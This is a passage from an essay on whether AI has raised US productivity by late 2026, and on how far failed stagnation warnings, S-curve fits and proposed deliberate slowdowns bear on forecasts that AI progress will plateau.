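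Productivity growth looks a little better over a longer period. Li (2026) reports in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. Capital and utilisation contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. Adjusted TFP growth rose from 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year, so only about a fifth of the pickup came from technical progress.

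If AI use had caused the pickup, the industries that adopted it fastest should have contributed more to growth than before. Li finds that professional services did, but information, finance and education did not. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that this pattern changed little over time. Carollo and colleagues think that most of the recent pickup has causes that predate generative AI.

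These weak figures do not rule out the early stages of a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57 percent chance that the economy was in a fast period based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. With data only up to 1997, when the computer revival had already begun, the results were similarly mixed. The comparison is useful, but the 1990s case is known to have ended in a boom, and an investment boom that led to nothing might have looked the same at this stage.

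### How Furman and Mihov read the figures

In Yicai's Chinese news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (July 2026), the economists Jason Furman of Harvard and Ilian Mihov of INSEAD drew opposite conclusions from the data. Furman calculated that productivity had grown an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 and had recently sped up slightly. He thought AI had helped, and he expected growth to settle at around 2.5 percent.

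Mihov found that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. He said 2026 was worse because the same workers with the same equipment were producing less. He saw no "AI miracle" and thought it too optimistic to cut interest rates in the hope of one.

Furman and Mihov disagree less about how much AI has contributed to productivity so far than about whether that small contribution will grow. Furman estimated that AI had added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew 2.1 percent a year over six and a half years, or between 14 and 15 percent in total, so even on his optimistic reading AI accounts for only about one-thirtieth of that growth. The strong third quarter weakens Mihov's point that productivity growth was slowing in 2026. It affects his main point only if total factor productivity also rose, because more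 capital and harder work could also explain a fast quarter.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Building a data centre adds to output, whether or not anyone later finds its AI useful. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the construction boom was raising demand and inflation (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He said productivity gains might later push prices down, but gave no date.

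Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.31 percent of American output, according to TechInformed. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the first four planned to spend up to about $740 billion in total that year. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon also owns many warehouses, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. But these totals leave out some of the data centres that companies lease, and leased centres are a growing share.

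To estimate how much a type of investment adds to growth, economists start with roughly this calculation:

contribution to growth ≈ share of output × growth rate of the investment

Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent that quarter. If such equipment made up 2 percent of output, it would add about 0.75 percentage points to growth. But much of it is imported, and imports do not count as American output. If two-thirds of the additional equipment were imported, the contribution would fall to about 0.25 percentage points.

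Soto and colleagues make this correction for software, data centres, power facilities and computers together. They find that these contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in quarters when imports rose sharply. A similar offset seems to have occurred in the third quarter. 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*, reports that business investment grew at a 16.1 percent rate while net exports took 3.21 points off growth. The net export figure covers all trade, so it overstates the part due to AI hardware.

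The four companies plan to increase their spending by about $330 billion in 2026, or around 1 percent of American output. That is a rough upper limit on the direct contribution to growth, which should be well below one percentage point because some of the money will go on foreign sites, imported chips and higher prices. AI investment may also replace other investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes part of the fall in house building to competition from data centres, though Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

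Spending on data centres can raise output per hour by itself. New servers count as more capital per worker, and suppliers with full order books work their staff and machines harder. Capital and utilisation account for just over half of productivity growth since 2023, so some of the apparent gain from using AI may come from building it. If so, that part of the growth would fade once companies stopped expanding their data centres.

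### How many firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Other surveys give much higher numbers. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69 percent of businesses use AI.

Part of the difference comes from how surveys count firms. TechInformed explains how an earlier Census figure of 18 percent can be consistent with a 78 percent estimate that gives more weight to large employers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but only 27 percent of employment. If every larger firm adopted AI and no small firm did, only 5 percent of firms would have adopted it, but they would employ 73 percent of workers. Those workers would not necessarily all use AI themselves.

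Most workers' use of AI is still light. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. That share includes companies where the effect was tiny, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gains.

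Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains from AI were smaller than executives perceived. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs. Such gains may not show up in national figures. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival can grow without making the country richer, and when a better product does benefit customers, statisticians may miss the improvement.

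### More code, but far fewer extra programs

Programming is a good place to look for early gains, because AI is unusually capable at it and software companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the developers were not simply submitting worse code.

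But a pull request is only a step toward finished software, and developers told to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. The study therefore cannot show that customers received twice as much useful software.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, the amount of coding per release had more than doubled. Some releases may have been larger or better, but downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that users gained less than the rise in coding would imply.

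Testing, reviewing, deciding what to build and limited demand for more software may have become the bottlenecks. A 30 percent rise in releases would still be a very large gain for most industries, but it is far below what one would expect from watching an AI system write code. Forecasts based on the speed of individual tasks will therefore tend to be too high.

### Missing jobs and young workers

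Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July 2026, according to Li, so there is no sign yet of mass job losses. But hiring has been weak, with employers adding an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and payrolls shrinking in November. Output is growing quickly while hours worked barely rise, which by definition means high productivity growth but does not show whether AI caused it.

The clearest effects may be on people starting their careers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. It cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records to compare occupations by how much AI could affect them. The paper's first version found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations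 relative to the least exposed.

The researchers allowed for changes at each firm, so a firm's general decline would not produce this result. But a firm that had hired too many young programmers during the pandemic could still have produced it if it later reduced their number and kept its other young staff. Mihov thinks such over-hiring explains the layoffs that technology companies attribute to AI. Soto and colleagues cite another study, based on CVs and job advertisements, in which firms affected younger workers by slowing hiring rather than dismissing people.

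In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. Axios reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the shortfall to people never being hired and mentions AI only as a possible cause.

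The size of the gap depends on assuming that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did during the long recovery from the 2008 crisis. The timing also raises doubts about AI's role, because ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have used AI to replace staff by then. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom better explain the start of the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

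The estimated 1.5 million missing jobs are about 1 percent of American employment. If AI had replaced all of them with no loss of output, it would have raised productivity by about 1 percent, twice Furman's estimate of its total effect. That is possible, but if AI were the main cause of the missing jobs, information and finance should probably be contributing more to productivity growth than before, and they are not.

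Brookings, a Washington think tank, considers the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right for employment as a whole, but slightly too dismissive of the findings on young workers, which come from large datasets and are consistent with each other.

### How the J-curve could hide a gain

The theory of the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed in a 2021 paper, predicts weak productivity alongside heavy investment. As with computers, statisticians count the hours that firms spend on reorganising but often miss the value of the result, so measured productivity falls at first and then rises, like the letter J.

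Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of output. The firm assigns five of them to work out how to use AI, and their changes eventually make everyone 10 percent more productive. The last column values their work at 5 units, the output they would otherwise have produced.

| Stage | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| Reorganising, no gains yet | 95 | 100 |
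| Reorganising, half the gains | 99.75 | 104.75 |
| Reorganisation finished | 110 | 110 |

The official figures show a fall of 5 percent in the first step, although the firm is producing as much value as before. In the last step they show a rise of about 10 percent, although the true increase is only 5 percent.

Furman applied this idea to the whole economy in July. Some firms have hired people to explore AI and become less productive for now, most have not really started, and perhaps a tenth already have large gains. If a tenth of the economy became 10 percent more productive and a fifth became 5 percent less productive, average productivity would not change. Furman expects the first two groups to catch up even if AI models stop improving, because businesses use only a small part of what the models can already do.

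A J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a percentage point of annual growth, but not an AI boom of 10 percent a year. To hide a true gain of even 1 percent a year, uncounted reorganisation work would have to grow by 1 percent of output every year. After three years it would account for about 3 percent of the country's working time. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily did all of this work, it would take nearly a fifth of their time.

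The best test of the J-curve is to compare similar firms that began reorganising at different times. Firms that started in 2023 should be past the dip by about 2028 and more productive than those that started later. If they aren't, the J-curve is a poor explanation for their weak results. Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early, so researchers would need to allow for that in the comparison.

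As another test, Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. The gap would have to exceed any difference in their trends before 2023. It should also appear in adjusted TFP as well as in output per hour, since a building boom can raise output per hour without raising TFP. In the industries that used computers most, TFP surged about five years into the computer investment boom. A similar delay after 2023 would put the gains at around 2028, though one precedent is a weak basis for an exact date.

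The end of 2030 is therefore a reasonable deadline for testing the J-curve theory. If by then adjusted TFP in the industries that use AI heavily has grown much faster than before 2023, and uncounted spending on reorganisation has levelled off, the theory will have explained the weak early figures well. If those industries have used AI intensively for years and their TFP is still growing at the old rate, the theory will have failed. Slow adoption would leave it untested, but a forecast of large gains by then would still have been wrong.

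## How much the stagnation record can tell us about AI

The economic figures for late 2026 fit both a coming boom and a disappointment, so it is tempting to judge forecasts of an AI plateau by how similar forecasts turned out. The argument from the stagnation warnings has four premises:

1. Confident warnings of permanent stagnation have usually failed.
2. They failed for reasons that also apply to predictions of an AI plateau.
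3. Other sets of past cases would give much the same answer.
4. A kind of warning that usually fails is no evidence for what it predicts.

If all of these hold, people can ignore anyone who confidently predicts that AI will stop improving.

### Growth came back at about its old rate

None of the warnings about weak demand came true as stated, but the growth that proved them wrong was fairly ordinary. American output per head grew at its long-run average of about 2 percent a year, and even Western Europe's Golden Age only doubled the usual rate. The record therefore counts against forecasts of a halt, but it doesn't support forecasts of 30 percent growth a year, which would be fifteen times the American average.

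The critics who forecast better than the stagnationists mostly expected a familiar pattern to repeat. Woytinsky, for instance, predicted the boom of 1946 from what had happened after the First World War. Forecasts that AI will have a small effect often rely on past patterns too. CBO expects output to grow by 1.8 percent a year with a small contribution from AI, which is close to what past growth alone would suggest. Someone who thinks the lesson of 1938 is to bet on the old trend should find that forecast reasonable.

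For AI capabilities, the same rule leads to a very different forecast, because the old trend is extremely fast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 4.3 months, or grows almost sevenfold a year. Someone who bets on both trends has to expect this pace to continue while economic growth hardly changes. Both could hold for a while if bottlenecks limit AI's effect on the economy. But the combination becomes harder to believe as AI takes over more of the work, and the stagnation record doesn't show which trend would break first.

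### Which causes of failure carry over

Krugman's 1990 forecast did not account for computers that firms were already using. Something very similar happened in AI in November 2024, when news organisations reported that gains from pretraining were shrinking. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months earlier. Reasoning models would keep progress going, but few people could tell at the time how much they would matter.

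Predictions of an AI plateau can also extrapolate from a bad period. Hansen's bad period lasted most of a decade, while the one for AI can be a single disappointing release, such as GPT-5 in August 2025, which makes the mistake easier to avoid. Anyone who extrapolates from the extraordinary summer and autumn of 2026 makes the opposite mistake of relying on a few good months.

Wrong birth forecasts have no real counterpart in AI, because AI progress over the next few years does not depend on how many children people have. Demand matters only indirectly, because customers' money helps pay for the next model. A backlog of postponed purchases, like the one that upset Hagen's forecast, does not itself make a model better.

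The biggest difference is in the resources that growth requires. In 1938 the American economy had idle factories and millions of idle workers, so it could recover with what it already had. Hansen's limits, population and territory, concerned firms' reasons to invest, and nobody doubted that the country could produce more. AI developers cannot keep up their recent pace with existing chips and power stations. Each year they need several times as much computing power, or better methods to replace it. People who expected recovery in 1938 were assuming much less than people who now expect AI to keep its recent pace into the 2030s, so an eventual AI slowdown is more plausible than permanent stagnation was.

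### Three reference classes

Using past cases to judge a forecast of an AI plateau raises the problem of which cases to count. A bank faces the same problem when it wants to know whether a new restaurant will survive. It could look at all restaurants, at those in the same street or at the owner's earlier ventures, and it might get three different survival rates. The most similar cases are usually too few to give a reliable rate, and a larger set includes restaurants that have little in common with the new one.

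The economic warnings are one possible reference class for predictions of an AI plateau. Even within that class, the track record depends on which warnings are counted, because those about slow productivity growth were more accurate than those about weak demand.

Predictions that AI would stall are more relevant here, but their accuracy varies by period. The sceptics of the 1960s and 1970s were largely right about the following decade or two, while claims since 2022 that AI has hit a wall have been wrong or misleading. These recent claims alone don't show that plateau forecasts are nearly worthless, because they are only a handful of cases about one technology over four years.

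The history of AI also supports an argument in the other direction, that people have overhyped AI so many times that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic. Muehlhauser had often encountered this view. He found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups tend to share assumptions, so the collection holds far fewer independent forecasts than its size suggests.

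The remaining class is the growth of single technologies, which always levels off eventually. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they neared their limits, and a faster type of engine replaced the first two. After ramjets reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, no country had enough reason to pay for the next step, and the record still stands. Cases like this make a plateau almost certain at some point, but they are very little help in predicting when.

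### Why the ceiling is so hard to see

Technologies that start fast and then level off follow an S-shaped curve. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which

growth rate = k × (1 − y ÷ L)

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the very start. When y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved.

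Suppose k is 100 percent a year. Growth today is 95 percent if the ceiling is 20 times the current level, and 99 percent if it is 100 times the current level. The second ceiling is five times as high as the first, but a forecaster would have to measure growth to within a few percentage points to tell them apart, and AI benchmarks are much noisier than that.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem can be worse. Real growth need not slow gradually, and if nothing slows it until it reaches half the ceiling, even perfect data from before that point contain no information about where the ceiling is. They also ran a simulation 500 times with a true ceiling of 1, taking five noisy measurements before the midpoint each time. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the initial growth rate in advance. Both averages are close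 to 1, but the researchers had set the method to expect a ceiling between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and a real forecaster would not have that help.

The errors tend to lean toward a plateau that is too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted curves usually put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It reports that some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that the forecasts are therefore least certain in a technology's early years, when they would be most useful.

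Oil is the classic case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970 and fell for decades, until fracking took it to new records. World output kept rising, while other forecasters kept announcing that the peak was near. The forecasters had plenty of data and were right that oil is finite. In July 2020 researchers fitted a curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

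*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds United Nations projections of falling birth rates and the International Energy Agency's forecasts of solar power. Year after year, forecasters expected each trend to flatten almost at once, and it did not. These cases show that experts can repeat the same error for years, but they were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail in general.

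None of this supports the optimists much, because if early data cannot show a low ceiling, they cannot rule one out either. Years of good fit to an exponential curve are therefore weak evidence that the next few years will fit too.

### An S-curve fitted to AI

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The think tank FAI reports in *empiricists vs extrapolators* that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day as the paper, and that both kept to the exponential trend.

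The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, but partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. They used the task lengths themselves, while METR uses logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors alike. A 10 percent error is six seconds for a model that manages one-minute tasks and 30 minutes for a model that manages five-hour tasks. After squaring, the second error counts 90,000 times as much. The curve was therefore fitted mostly to the newest few models, and a few recent points are weak evidence about a long-run ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and offered their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

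Their paper also models AI's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. They prove that when several such curves start to slow at different times, their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Airspeed grew similarly as new engines took over from older ones. On this view, whether AI progress continues depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives in time.

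Hansen asked a similar question about the next invention on the scale of the railway. Terborgh replied that many small improvements can have as much effect as one large invention, and his reply applies to AI as well.

The two-part model's path diverges from METR's trend after about July 2026, but METR's chart stopped in May, too early to test this difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Other evidence points against a plateau. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still rising fast, though they were getting harder to measure.

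### How much a warning should change one's mind

A forecaster needs a starting estimate before judging how much a warning should change it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version of this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a d ÷ (t + d) chance of ending within the next d years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within two more is 2 ÷ 9, or 22 percent.

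The rule's result depends on the starting date chosen for the trend, so choosing that date is another way of choosing a reference class. If the trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, it is little more than two years old, and the formula gives almost 50 percent. If it began with the revival of neural networks in 2012, the formula gives about 12 percent.

Take 20 percent as the starting estimate, or prior. Suppose that prominent people warn of a plateau 60 percent of the time when one is coming and 40 percent of the time when one isn't. These rates are invented, since nobody has enough cases to measure them. In 100 such periods, 20 would end in a plateau, and warnings would come before 12 of those. The other 80 would not, but 32 of them would have warnings anyway. After a warning, the chance of a plateau is

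12 ÷ (12 + 32) ≈ 27 percent

In this example, a warning raises the chance of a plateau by only seven points, and 32 of the 44 warnings, or 73 percent, are false alarms. So a kind of warning can fail nearly three times out of four and still be slight evidence for what it predicts. It would be evidence against a plateau only if people were more likely to give warnings when no plateau was coming than when one was. The argument from failed stagnation warnings goes wrong because a high failure rate may just mean that the event is rare.

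The next table compares this common kind of warning with one from people who raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time.

| Chance of a plateau beforehand, percent | After a common warning, percent | After a selective warning, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 40 |
| 20 | 27 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 86 |

When forecasters often warn of a plateau, another warning should leave a reader's estimate of the odds mostly unchanged. A warning can change a person's mind if the forecaster gives one only when the evidence specifically points to a plateau, so it matters how the forecaster arrived at the prediction.

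The stagnation record can't supply the missing rates, because it is a biased sample of famous warnings and leaves out periods with few warnings before real slowdowns, such as the early 1970s. To work out how informative warnings are, we would need to count those periods too.

Repeated warnings add little when they are based on the same evidence. If ten commentators predict a plateau after the same disappointing release, a reader who has also seen the release learns almost nothing from their predictions. Hansen and his followers likewise saw the same unemployment figures as everybody else.

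### Slowing AI on purpose

Policy could also produce a plateau. After 1938 governments wanted more growth, and their efforts to get it tended to make the pessimists' predictions fail. By contrast, several AI industry leaders now want slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up, while promising that "progress will still seem fast".

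Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

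These measures would cause a delay much too short to be called a plateau. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the proposed wait would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay in pretraining would set progress back by only two or three days, because other research would continue. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a similar delay for superintelligence. Researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

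Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If they are about right, the wait would set progress back by roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which would be hard to see on a chart covering several years.

Stronger measures could stop AI capabilities from advancing. Amodei's outline would let the government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, and a government that used this power against every leading company could keep capabilities at their current level. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

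If governments imposed a lasting pause, a forecast that AI would stop improving by 2029 could come true without any technical limit. It should count as correct if it covered every cause, but a forecast that gains from scaling would run out would remain unresolved. Forecasts of rapid progress need a matching condition. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody slows development substantially. "Substantially" is so vague that forecasters could use it to excuse almost any miss, but Lifland's own estimates help define it. If a 60-to-90-day wait delays progress by about two months, it could not explain a forecast that was wrong by two years.

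Like Samuelson's 1961 warning, a frightening forecast of fast AI progress could fail because governments acted on it. Sandberg and colleagues would call that a success, as they do when a gloomy epidemic forecast persuades people to take precautions. Anyone scoring AI forecasts would need to record any such government response before deciding that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### A plateau forecast that deserves weight

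A forecast of a plateau is much more useful if the forecaster explains what will stop progress. An engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out roughly how fast they could fly, and an economist could have asked who would pay for something faster. Other people could then have checked the reasoning without waiting for the speed record to stop rising. The forecaster also needs to give a date by which the forecast can be judged. Hansen named two limits but didn't say when it should be clear whether they had kept the economy from recovering.

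*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, comes closer because it named a limit, a measure and a date, though for a slowdown and not a halt. It reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that teaches models to reason, and they could not keep increasing it that fast. If that training takes 1 percent of a company's computing power, the company can make it 50 times larger by using half of what it already has. After that, the training can at most double without new machines.

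Time horizons are a weak measure of AI progress, partly because tenfold growth soon takes them past the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Equal multiples may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but a forecaster who treated every tenfold gain as equally hard could mistake an easy stretch for a breakthrough or a hard one for a plateau.

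Different measures can also disagree about how capable AI is now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmarks implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's indicated. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends suggest. A forecaster who predicted a plateau without naming a measure could claim success if any one of them flattened.

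The forecast also needs a result that would prove it wrong. For example, someone might predict that electricity shortages will limit growth in the power used by the largest training runs to 20 percent a year after 2028. They might predict that, as a result, the share of a fixed set of month-long software projects that the best AI system can finish will rise by less than 5 percentage points between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. If the share rises by more than 15 points, the plateau forecast has failed. If it stays flat while power use keeps doubling, the forecaster was right about the plateau but wrong about its cause. If governments block large training runs in those years, the forecast is unresolved.
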